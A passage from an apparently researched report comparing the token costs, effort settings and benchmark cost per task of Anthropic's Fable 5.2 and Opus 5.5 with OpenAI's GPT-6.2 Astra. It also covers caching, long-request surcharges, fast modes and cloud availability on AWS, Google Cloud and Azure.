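times its cost on Fable 5.1. The two are equal when *g* is 25%, so a task that uses over 25% more tokens costs more in spite of the lower rates.

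If only the output grows, it can grow by more than 25% before a task costs more than it did on Fable 5.1. The break-even growth is 25% divided by output's share of the old bill. In the example agent session, which costs $5.00 on Fable 5.2, output made up 48% of the bill on Fable 5.1, so the break-even growth is about 52%.

When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it also cut the input and output rates by 20%, to $4 and $20. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes most of the saving beyond the price cut to the default effort level, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium. In an Artificial Analysis test cited by Digital Matters, however, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task at max effort, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5. Even at the 20% lower price, using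 63% more tokens makes each task about 30% more expensive.

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort affects how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before returning to the user, as well as how much it thinks. Higher effort therefore increases both input and output.

### The cost of failed attempts

Customers want a result they can use, and the model may need several attempts to produce one. If an attempt costs *c* in tokens and *h* in someone's time to check it, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, a usable result costs on average

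(*c* + *h*) ÷ *p*

Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. In tokens alone, each success costs an average of $4.00 on the cheap model and $6.25 on the expensive one. If checking each attempt takes $10 of someone's time, the figures become $24.00 and $18.75. The expensive model costs less per success whenever checking costs more than $3 per attempt.

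The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that failed because a task was too hard for it will probably fail again, so the formula understates the weaker model's cost on the hardest tasks.

### The FrontierCode results

The best cost figures for Fable 5.2 come from FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether code is good enough to merge, created by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the original version, at about 40 hours of work per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 graded code using hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist. The checklist covered whether the code worked, whether it broke anything else, and whether it followed the project's style and conventions.

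The costs below come from Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the model.

| Model and effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | About 45% | $6.72 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 |

Franzen thought the $6.72 figure was probably the most useful number in the release for engineering teams. Fable at high effort nearly matched Opus at max for about half the money, even though Fable's list price is double. If the two models used a similar mix of tokens, Opus must have used between 1.9 and 3.8 times as many as Fable, depending on how much of the bill went on cache reads, which cost the same on both models.

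This comparison is between Fable at its default effort and Opus at its most expensive setting. With both at max, Fable cost three and a half times as much as Opus for almost the same score. Opus at medium or high would have cost much less than $12.82, perhaps with only a slightly lower score. In the Artificial Analysis test, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5 at max for a little over a fifth of the cost. The FrontierCode figures are therefore weak evidence that Fable is generally cheaper, though they are good evidence against running Opus at max on hard coding tasks.

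Raising Fable's effort setting from xhigh to max, the top setting, tripled the cost and lowered the score by 3.4 points. Some of that drop could be chance, but a customer would need a strong reason to pay the extra $30.51 per task.

The choice between high and xhigh is closer. Xhigh costs $7.47 more per task and scores about 4 points higher. If the scores are treated as success rates, the formula above favors xhigh only when each attempt also costs more than roughly $75 in someone's time. That is plausible for a change a senior engineer has to review carefully, but unlikely for a small bug fix.

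Lower effort may not be better value either. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model worthwhile only at high effort, and less effective at medium and low.

### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 per task in the company's Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests that includes FrontierCode, with the model at max effort. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task for each test, including cached input and thinking, and then averages these costs using the tests' weights in the index. The figure is neither the cost of running the whole index nor an estimate for an everyday request.

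| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens, whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, max | 65 | $26.54 | 275 million |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh | 50 | $10.85 | 110 million |
| Fable 5.1, low | 38 | $4.47 | |

The figures for Fable 5.1 come from version 5.0 of the index and those for Fable 5.2 from version 5.0.1. Both versions use the same nine tests, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

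Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost about $13 per task at its most expensive effort setting, 2.9 times as much as at its cheapest. Fable 5.2 at max costs about twice as much as that on the same index. Since its rates are 20% lower, it must have used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. An increase of 25% would have been enough to cancel out the lower rates. The score rose by 15 points, but customers who run Fable at max will probably pay more after upgrading.

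Fable 5.2 was also slow at max effort, taking 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Artificial Analysis measured its output at 103 tokens per second, about 50% faster than Fable 5.1 at max, so slow text generation doesn't explain the difference. At that speed, fast mode would cost a little over $50 per hour saved in the example session, rather than the $40 estimated earlier from Fable 5.1's speed.

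The index run also shows how the cost of agent work splits between input and output. Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens and produced less than 1% as many output tokens. At list prices, the output would cost $11,000, and the input would cost about $5,700 if all of it were read from the cache. Each 1% of the input written to the five-minute cache instead would add about $2,800.

### Conflicting reports about Fable 5.1

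In September, after the cut in the price of cache reads, Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 at max effort, $3.76 compared with $3.14 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, which added about $2.02 per task, while the cheaper cache reads saved only $1.40. These figures come from an older version of the index, with much cheaper tasks, and can't be compared with the $26.54 for Fable 5.2.

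By contrast, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan wrote in a launch testimonial that Fable 5.1 matched or slightly beat Fable 5 in the company's tests "at a lower cost per task". Cognition planned to move Devin's Opus 5 work to Fable 5.1 on launch day. Yan gave no figure for the saving, and Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, but Cognition had a strong incentive to calculate the cost correctly because it pays for the model.

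*Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026) compared the two models over 57 runs for Firecrawl, a company that sells web data tools for agents. Fable 5.1 generated more output than Fable 5 at every effort level, but only 12% more at high effort, compared with 37% at low and 30% at max.

Applying different increases to the example agent session shows how much this matters. The session cost $8.50 on Fable 5.

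| Change in output on Fable 5.1 | Session cost | Change from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 | 26% less |
| 12% more (Bray, high effort) | $6.61 | 22% less |
| 70% more (Artificial Analysis, max effort) | $8.35 | 2% less |

A customer who ran long, well-cached sessions at high effort would have saved money, while one who ran shorter tasks at max effort would have paid more. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, works through long tasks, so its usage was probably closer to the first case.

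Fable 5.2 is simpler to assess because every rate fell by the same proportion. Customers can compare costs by running a sample of their own tasks on both versions at the same effort level. If the effort level also changed, they couldn't tell what caused a difference in cost.

### The case for starting with Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5 charges half of Fable's rates for everything except cache reads. The example session costs $5.00 on Fable and would cost $2.80 on Opus 5.5 with the same number of tokens. Fable would have to do the job with 44% fewer tokens to match that price.

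It probably won't on ordinary work. A leaderboard on the Kotlin programming language's website, updated on November 20, compares coding agents by the share of tasks they resolve and their average cost. All the models below ran in Claude Code at high effort.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Cost per task | Cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | $1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | $3.58 |
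| Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | $0.32 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | $0.15 |

Fable 5.1 used 30% more tokens than Opus but resolved slightly fewer tasks. Its input and output rates were two and a half times as high as Opus's, though its cache reads cost only a quarter more. If Fable 5.2 used the same tokens as Fable 5.1, a task would cost about $2.11 at its rates, still two and a half times as much as on Opus. Fable 5.2 is a better model than Fable 5.1, but Opus already resolved three-quarters of the tasks, so even if Fable 5.2 resolved all of them, its token cost per resolved task would be higher.

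The previous generation showed a similar pattern. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 led many benchmarks at a lower cost per task than Fable 5. On the older version of its index, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62, both at max effort, but Fable 5 cost about a third more per task ($3.14 compared with $2.34).

Opus 5.5 is also an alternative for anyone still using Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the two perform at the same level on most work, and Opus 5.5's input and output rates are 60% lower than Fable 5.1's, while Fable 5.2's are only 20% lower.

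Anthropic advises starting with Opus. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on the day of the release, recommends trying a different effort level before a different model. Above high effort, however, one more level can cost as much as a bigger model, so Osmani suggests testing the next model up at lower effort instead. The FrontierCode results fit this advice well.

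Some people have good reasons to ignore the advice. Mowshowitz uses Opus 5.5 at max for editing because he finds it better than Fable 5.2 for that work. He also argues that people who use few tokens gain more from not having to think about settings, which seems right for someone who spends a few dollars a month.

### When Fable is worth the extra money

Fable costs less per finished task than Opus when Opus fails often enough. Ignoring the cost of checking results, this happens when the ratio of Fable's success rate to Opus's is higher than the same ratio for cost per attempt. The table applies this to scores on Anthropic's product page. The last column shows how many times as much as an Opus attempt a Fable attempt could cost before Opus became cheaper per finished task.

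| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Highest worthwhile cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 1.94 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 1.27 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 1.21 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 1.12 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 1.02 |

With the same number of tokens, the example session costs 1.79 times as much on Fable as on Opus. Only on the Remote Labor Index does Fable score enough higher than Opus to justify the extra cost. This comparison is rough because some tests give partial credit and the two models wouldn't use the same number of tokens.

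For many companies, Fable becomes cheaper than Opus per finished task once people's time is counted. If checking each attempt at a scientific task took $20 of a researcher's time, a success would cost about $39 on Opus and $34 on Fable, based on the session costs and the Terminal-Bench-Science scores. For computer use, where the success rates are nearly equal, checking would have to cost about $89 per attempt before Fable became cheaper.

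Someone usually has to check a model's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from everyday work at the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Osmani recommends Fable for major refactors and migrations, planning software architecture, and long unsupervised runs. These are jobs where a failure can waste hours before anyone notices. Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web hosting company Vercel, told Anthropic that the team finished projects in a few days with Fable 5.2 after spending weeks on them with other models. Anthropic selected that account for its launch, so it is weak evidence of typical results, but saving weeks of work would cover the cost of a great many tokens.

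Osmani suggests starting Fable at medium effort on these jobs and moving up to high if needed. LeMagIT, however, found the model less effective at medium. High is the default, and the FrontierCode figures make it a sensible place to start.

### Fable as an adviser to a cheaper model

Franzen notes that Claude Code lets a less expensive model do the work and consult Fable when it gets stuck. The customer then pays Fable's rates only for the consultations.

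The saving depends on how much of the conversation Fable has to read. Suppose Opus runs the example session for $2.80, and Fable outputs 3,000 tokens in each consultation, with none of its input cached.

| Input per consultation | Cost of each | Consultations before the total passes $5.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | $0.52 | 4 |
| 200,000 tokens | $1.72 | 1 |

Using Fable only as an adviser to a cheaper model can cost much less than running the whole session on Fable, if the questions are short and well chosen. If Fable has to read the entire conversation each time, two consultations are enough to make the combination more expensive than Fable alone. An adviser also can't help if the cheaper model doesn't realize that it has gone wrong.

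Fable can instead plan the work and have cheaper models carry it out. Osmani recommends Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 for subagents, the helper agents that search files, read logs or write summaries, because the main model can easily spot their mistakes. Matt Lee, an engineer at the software monitoring company Datadog, compared Fable in this role to an incident commander who sends faster models to gather information.

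The Kotlin leaderboard has one example of mixing models, though without Fable. The coding agent Junie, using Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, resolved 69.7% of tasks at $0.35 each. It cost 58% less than Opus alone in Claude Code, but its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower. Part of the difference may come from the agent software, but the result suggests that dividing work between models can save more than the 20% cut in Fable's rates.

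## The price beside OpenAI's and other rivals'

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Both rates were 20% lower than those of the model's closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 and $50. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2.

The two models now cost the same for a short request. Fable is still cheaper for very long requests and for most agents that reuse a lot of cached text.

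### The gap at launch and how it closed

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same input and output rates, so the November cut gave Anthropic a lower headline price than OpenAI's flagship. Franzen reports that Fable also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on two coding tests in the comparison Anthropic published at launch, with 49.1% against 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% against 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had been gaining ground on Claude Code with lower prices.

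In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) describes OpenAI's effort since September to offer flagship-level performance for much less money, with two cheaper models before this one. The timing of OpenAI's price cut therefore doesn't show that the cut was a response to Anthropic.

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale at its old price, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 is therefore still 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and customers who still use GPT-6 Astra pay 25% more than they would for its successor. The table compares the rates per million tokens, using OpenAI's price list of November 21 and, for long requests, the sources discussed below.

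| | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $8 | $10 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $50 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Shorter cache write | $10 (5 minutes) | $10 (30 minutes) | $12.50 (30 minutes) |
| Longer cache write | $16 (1 hour) | $20 (12 hours) | $25 (12 hours) |
| Input, requests above 272,000 input tokens | $8 | $16 | $20 |
| Output, same requests | $40 | $60 | $75 |
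| Batch input and output | $4 and $20 | $4 and $20 | $5 and $25 |

OpenAI also sells a middle option for work that can wait a few hours. Eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra cost 30% less than the standard price if the customer accepts a two-hour window ($5.60 and $28), or 40% less for an eight-hour window ($4.80 and $24).

Both companies add 10% for keeping processing in a chosen region, though Anthropic's surcharge covers only the United States. Both also charge one cent per web search, plus the tokens the search adds.

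### Cache prices and how long a cache lasts

OpenAI cut the price of cache reads by 60%, much more than its other rates. They still cost twice as much as Fable's.

The example agent session, in which most of the input comes from the cache, costs $5.00 on Fable 5.2. The same token counts would cost $8.50 on GPT-6 Astra and $5.60 on GPT-6.2 Astra. For this kind of work, Fable was 41% cheaper than OpenAI's flagship at launch, about twice the difference in headline rates, and it is still 11% cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra.

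OpenAI's caches last longer than Anthropic's, however. Anthropic charges $10 for five minutes of storage, and OpenAI charges the same for 30. OpenAI's caching guide gives 30 minutes and 12 hours as minimum lifetimes, and the company may keep the text for longer. Cache reads cost the same at both companies.

On Fable, an agent that often pauses for ten minutes would need the one-hour cache, which raises the cost of the example session to $6.20. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheaper cache would last through the pauses, so the session would still cost $5.60.

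The 12-hour cache suits a document that people consult a few times a day. Storing a 200,000-token manual costs $4.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra, and each later reading costs 8 cents. If the readings are more than an hour apart, Fable's cache will have expired, so each one costs $1.60 as ordinary input. Three readings would cost $4.16 on Astra and $4.80 on Fable, and five would cost $4.32 on Astra and $8.00 on Fable.

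### The surcharge on long requests

OpenAI charges more for requests with over 272,000 input tokens, roughly 1.1 million characters of English. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for the older model, says that input and caching for these requests cost double and output costs one and a half times as much. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens.

TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, which draws on OpenAI's model page, gives the same rule for the new version. OpenAI's November price list shows only the ordinary rates, so a customer who relies on it alone could budget too little. Anthropic has no such surcharge.

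A request with 300,000 uncached input tokens and 10,000 output tokens shows the difference:

- Fable 5.2: 300,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 + 10,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.80
- GPT-6.2 Astra: 300,000 × $16 ÷ 1,000,000 + 10,000 × $60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $5.40

Because the surcharge covers the whole request, the price jumps at the threshold. With 10,000 tokens of output, a request with exactly 272,000 input tokens costs $2.58 on GPT-6.2 Astra. One more input token raises the price to $4.95. Removing 28,000 tokens from the 300,000-token prompt would cut its cost by more than half.

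An agent can cross the threshold even if no one sends it a long document. The 100-step agent described earlier passes 272,000 tokens at step 52, so 49 of its steps would incur the surcharge on OpenAI's models.

The table compares four jobs, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Job | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request (2,000 in, 600 out) | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
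| Example agent session | $5.00 | $5.60 | $8.50 |
| Long request (300,000 in, 10,000 out) | $2.80 | $5.40 | $6.75 |
| 100-step agent with caching | $14.40 | $30.72 | $61.07 |

The surcharge adds about $11 to the 100-step agent's bill on GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can avoid it by having their software summarize older parts of the conversation before the conversation reaches the threshold, though the model may then lose details it needs later.

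OpenAI's enterprise rate card of October 31 exempts every Codex model from the surcharge when users sign in with a ChatGPT account, but not when they connect an API key. The card predates GPT-6.2, so companies planning to rely on the exemption should check that it still holds.

### OpenAI's fast and ultrafast modes

OpenAI's fast mode costs twice the standard rate, like Anthropic's. OpenAI also sells a third speed, called ultrafast. For GPT-6.2 Astra, ultrafast costs three times the standard rate through February 28, 2027, and six times from March 1.

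| Mode | Input | Output | Cache read | Claimed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, fast | $16 | $80 | $0.40 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fast | $16 | $80 | $0.80 | Up to 2.5 times standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ultrafast to February 28 | $24 | $120 | $1.20 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ultrafast from March 1 | $48 | $240 | $2.40 | |

The 2.5 in the second row is OpenAI's general figure for fast mode, and GPT-6.2 Astra may fall short of it. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a gateway that measures the models it offers, recorded 35 tokens per second for the older Astra at standard speed and 65 in fast mode in early September, or 1.9 times the speed for double the price. At those speeds, fast mode would have saved 13 minutes on the example session for an extra $8.50, or about $39 per hour saved.

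Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second without fast mode, well above OpenRouter's figure for GPT-6 Astra with fast mode. The two companies tested at different times and probably in different ways, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be faster than its predecessor. Still, a customer who wants speed should time both models at the standard rate before paying double for either.

OpenAI's best-known speed figure for ultrafast is for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and cheaper model than GPT-6.2 Astra. *Ultrafast mode preview* reported up to 14 times the standard speed, or 750 tokens per second, for Sol running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. A day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) listed prices for all three speeds but no measurements.

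The example session would cost $16.80 in ultrafast mode at the introductory price and $33.60 from March. A company building a product around ultrafast this winter should budget for the March price.

When a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may run some fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate, while Anthropic's API returns an error. OpenAI's approach needs less code, but a program has to read the `service_tier` field in each reply to know which speed it got.

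ChatGPT subscribers can use their plan's allowance for faster modes. On the October rate card, GPT-6 Astra uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate in fast mode and eight times the standard rate in ultrafast. Claude subscribers have to buy usage credits for fast mode even if they have allowance left.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI's cheaper models

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both expensive compared with models one step down. Franzen says Fable's rates are twice those of Meta's Muse Wonder, which puts Muse Wonder's at $4 and $20, the same as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

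| Model | Company | Input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 | November 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | November 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | November 9 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | $4 | $20 | November 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | November 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1 | $5 | October 31 |

GPT-6.2 Sol may be a more serious competitor for ordinary coding work than GPT-6.2 Astra. It costs a quarter as much as Fable and, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic's model at the same price as Sol, $2 and $10, is Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic has matched OpenAI's price at the top of the range, but Opus 5.5, its recommended model for everyday work, costs twice as much as Sol.

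Most customers couldn't choose Google's strongest model when Fable 5.2 came out. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and the model was still in limited release on November 9. Developers could use Gemini 4 Argon instead.

Anthropic has a clearer price advantage for vetted customers. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable, which makes it 60% cheaper than OpenAI's cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber ($20 and $100), and 20% cheaper than OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind ($10 and $50).

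### Why equal token prices don't mean equal bills

Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat a long word as a single token while another breaks it into three, and the differences can be larger for computer code or languages other than English. If a report came to 100,000 tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra and 115,000 on Fable, reading it would cost 80 cents on Astra and 92 cents on Fable at the same price per token.

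In the example agent session, Fable would lose its price advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra if it used 12% more tokens. A difference of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's own change of tokenizer with Opus 4.7 raised the token count for the same text by roughly 30%. Customers can check the difference by sending the same documents to both APIs and comparing the token counts in the replies.

The models also generate different amounts of text for the same job, and this usually matters more. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* found that the same task cost twice as much on one model as on the other, even though both were priced at $10 and $50.

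In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Willison (2026) offers a small check on that claim in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and records what the drawing costs.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in cost | Estimated change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
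| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ | 37% less | 21% fewer |
| Xhigh | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ | 48% less | 35% fewer |
| Max | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ | 40% more | 75% more |

The last column assumes that output makes up nearly the whole bill, which is reasonable for such a short prompt. The new model used fewer tokens at the two lower settings and far more at max, where the extra tokens outweighed the 20% price cut. Each result comes from a single drawing, so another run could give quite different numbers. But Fable 5.2 showed a similar pattern on much larger tests, and max is probably a poor default on either model.

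### The one direct comparison of cost per task

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher and cost 5% as much per task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

Since the two models have the same headline rates, a twentyfold difference in cost would have to come mainly from how many tokens each model used and how much of its input came from the cache. Effort settings could explain part of it. On FrontierCode, raising Fable's effort from high to max multiplied its cost by nearly seven. If OpenAI's figure was for Fable at max effort, and switching to high saved as much on this test, Fable would still cost about three times as much as Astra.

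The two scores also don't cover exactly the same work. OpenAI said Fable's score left out nine tasks that had run with a fallback model. And OpenAI chose which test to publicize. The result is decent evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than Fable on long office tasks, but customers shouldn't expect their own bills to fall by 95%.

OpenAI's comparison with its own older model is easier to believe. On the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost. Lower rates alone can't explain the saving, because even cache reads, which had the largest cut, cost 40% of their old price. The new model probably used fewer tokens too.

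The gains don't seem to extend to every kind of work. EconoTimes reports that Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra no better than GPT-6 Astra on its Coding Agent Index. Willison noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored a little below Fable 5.2 on various tests, and preferred Fable's animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot.

Early users also described problems that cost per task may not capture. Keverenge lists unproductive loops, work that stopped before it was finished, and confusing replies. Willison quotes the software developer Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Two hours later, it had stopped to ask about the name of a video file that one of its helper agents was using. Such an interruption uses few tokens, but it can waste hours if nobody is watching. OpenAI said some reviewers may have missed improvements it made just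 before the release, so paying customers may see fewer of these problems.

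## Availability on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Companies can buy Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, usually at the same $8 and $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges directly. The price can be higher for customers who need processing to stay in one part of the world. On November 10, the day after the release, ModelIndex.ai listed the model as available on all three.

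### Why companies buy through a cloud

A company that rents computing from one of these clouds already has a contract and a monthly invoice. Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in saying so, argues that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. Anthropic heard something similar from its own customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that adds a supplier trusted with sensitive data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts.

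Another reason is that large companies often promise to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount, and Claude usage can count toward that amount. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says it counts for eligible Azure customers with a Microsoft Enterprise Agreement, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes the same benefit for Google Cloud customers.

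Suppose a company has promised to spend $1 million on Azure this year and is on course to fall $50,000 short. If it has to pay the shortfall anyway, its first $50,000 of Claude usage costs nothing extra. That would cover 10,000 of the $5.00 agent sessions in the example from earlier sections.

Administrators can also control access to Claude with the accounts and permissions they use for their other cloud services. On Google's own Claude service, for example, a person or program needs a role with permission to call the model.

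### Who operates the service

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each offer Claude through two services. Amazon operates Amazon Bedrock, and Google operates one of the two services on Google Cloud. Anthropic operates the other four, including both on Azure.

The operator is usually also the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the cloud provider as data processor for Bedrock and the Google-managed service, and Anthropic for the rest. A bank that already uses AWS can therefore avoid adding another data supplier by choosing Bedrock over Claude Platform on AWS, but a bank that uses Azure can't avoid it.

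The services Anthropic operates tend to have more of its features. For example, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, isn't available on Bedrock or the Google-managed service. Anthropic's arrangement for complying with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers eligible features of the services it operates. Organizations that handle health records on Bedrock or the Google-managed service have to rely on the cloud company's arrangements instead.

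### AWS: Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS

Amazon Bedrock offers models from several companies through one service. When it announced Fable 5 in June, AWS (2026) said Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure. Customers can combine Claude with Amazon's tools, such as Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and Knowledge Bases, which lets a model search a company's documents.

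Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's developer service with AWS sign-in and billing. It has Anthropic's own interface and features, including Managed Agents.

AWS's most detailed information on Fable is for version 5.1 and may not apply to 5.2. Amazon's Bedrock documentation says Fable 5.1 supports only the standard service tier. Bedrock's other tiers are Priority, which costs more and responds faster; Flex, which costs less for work that can wait; and Reserved, which provides dedicated capacity. If Fable 5.2 has the same limit, Bedrock customers can't use Flex to reduce their bills.

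Bedrock can keep requests in a single region, spread them across regions within a geography such as the US or the EU, or send them anywhere in the world. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of an AWS article, lists only the US and global options for Fable 5.1 at its September launch. A company that had to keep its data in Europe would have needed another service or another model.

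AWS also made Fable 5.1 available through Bedrock in GovCloud, its separate set of US regions for government agencies and their contractors. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 doesn't mention GovCloud, so agencies may want to confirm that the new version is available there before planning an upgrade.

### Google Cloud: two managers, one bill

Google bills customers for both of its Claude services. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the first as part of Agent Platform, Google's service for building software with AI models. Google operates this first Claude service and sets its prices and rate limits.

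Anthropic manages the second service and promises that all Claude models and features will be available there as soon as they launch. Both services run the model on Google's computers, so a customer who just wants Claude to run on Google Cloud can choose either.

Customers of the Google-managed service on Google Cloud can buy Claude by the token, but they can also pay a fixed fee for provisioned throughput, which reserves capacity for them. The fixed fee suits heavy, steady traffic, because a company that uses only half of its reserved capacity pays twice as much per token as one that uses all of it.

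Google also offers the widest choice of locations. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* lists global, regional and multi-region options. Claude Code accepts `eu` as a region for fast mode on Agent Platform, which suggests that the platform runs at least some current Claude models within the EU. Google Cloud is probably the first service to check for a European company with strict location rules.

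### Microsoft Azure: one operator, two hosts

Azure customers get Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service for developers that is separate from the Microsoft Copilot assistant. Anthropic sells and operates Claude there, according to Microsoft documentation cited by Tech Wire Asia (2026), and the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill.

Customers choose where the model runs when they set it up. With "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft's computers receive the request, run the model and return the answer. With "Hosted on Anthropic", Anthropic's infrastructure does this instead, and data may leave Azure.

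Anthropic recommends Azure hosting to customers who need the model to run in their Azure environment, and its own hosting to those who want the full set of API features or a model that isn't available on Azure yet. Anthropic aims to make the two options equal over time.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 is available with Azure hosting. Anthropic's product page lists Foundry as a place to buy the model but specifies the host only for fast mode. When Azure hosting became generally available, Verdict reported that it offered only Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. A company that needs Azure hosting should check that it can select Fable 5.2 with that option before building on the model.

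Some Azure customers may not be able to buy Claude. An earlier version of Microsoft's setup guide excluded student accounts, free trials, accounts that run on startup credits, and subscriptions bought through Microsoft's resellers. It also excluded sponsored subscriptions that use only Azure credits. If such an account had a credit card on file, Microsoft would charge the card instead of using the credits.

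### Claude Consumption Units

Customers of Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry won't see tokens on their bills. They will see Claude Consumption Units (CCUs), which cost $0.01 each. Anthropic calculates the price of the tokens in dollars, subtracts any negotiated discount, and converts the result into units:

CCUs = list price in dollars × (1 − discount) ÷ 0.01

The example agent session costs $5.00 at list price and appears as 500 units. A discount reduces the number of units, but each unit still costs one cent.

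| Example session | Cost | Units on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no discount | $5.00 | 500 |
| Standard, 10% discount | $4.50 | 450 |
| US-only processing, no discount | $5.50 | 550 |
| Fast mode in Foundry, no discount | $10.00 | 1,000 |

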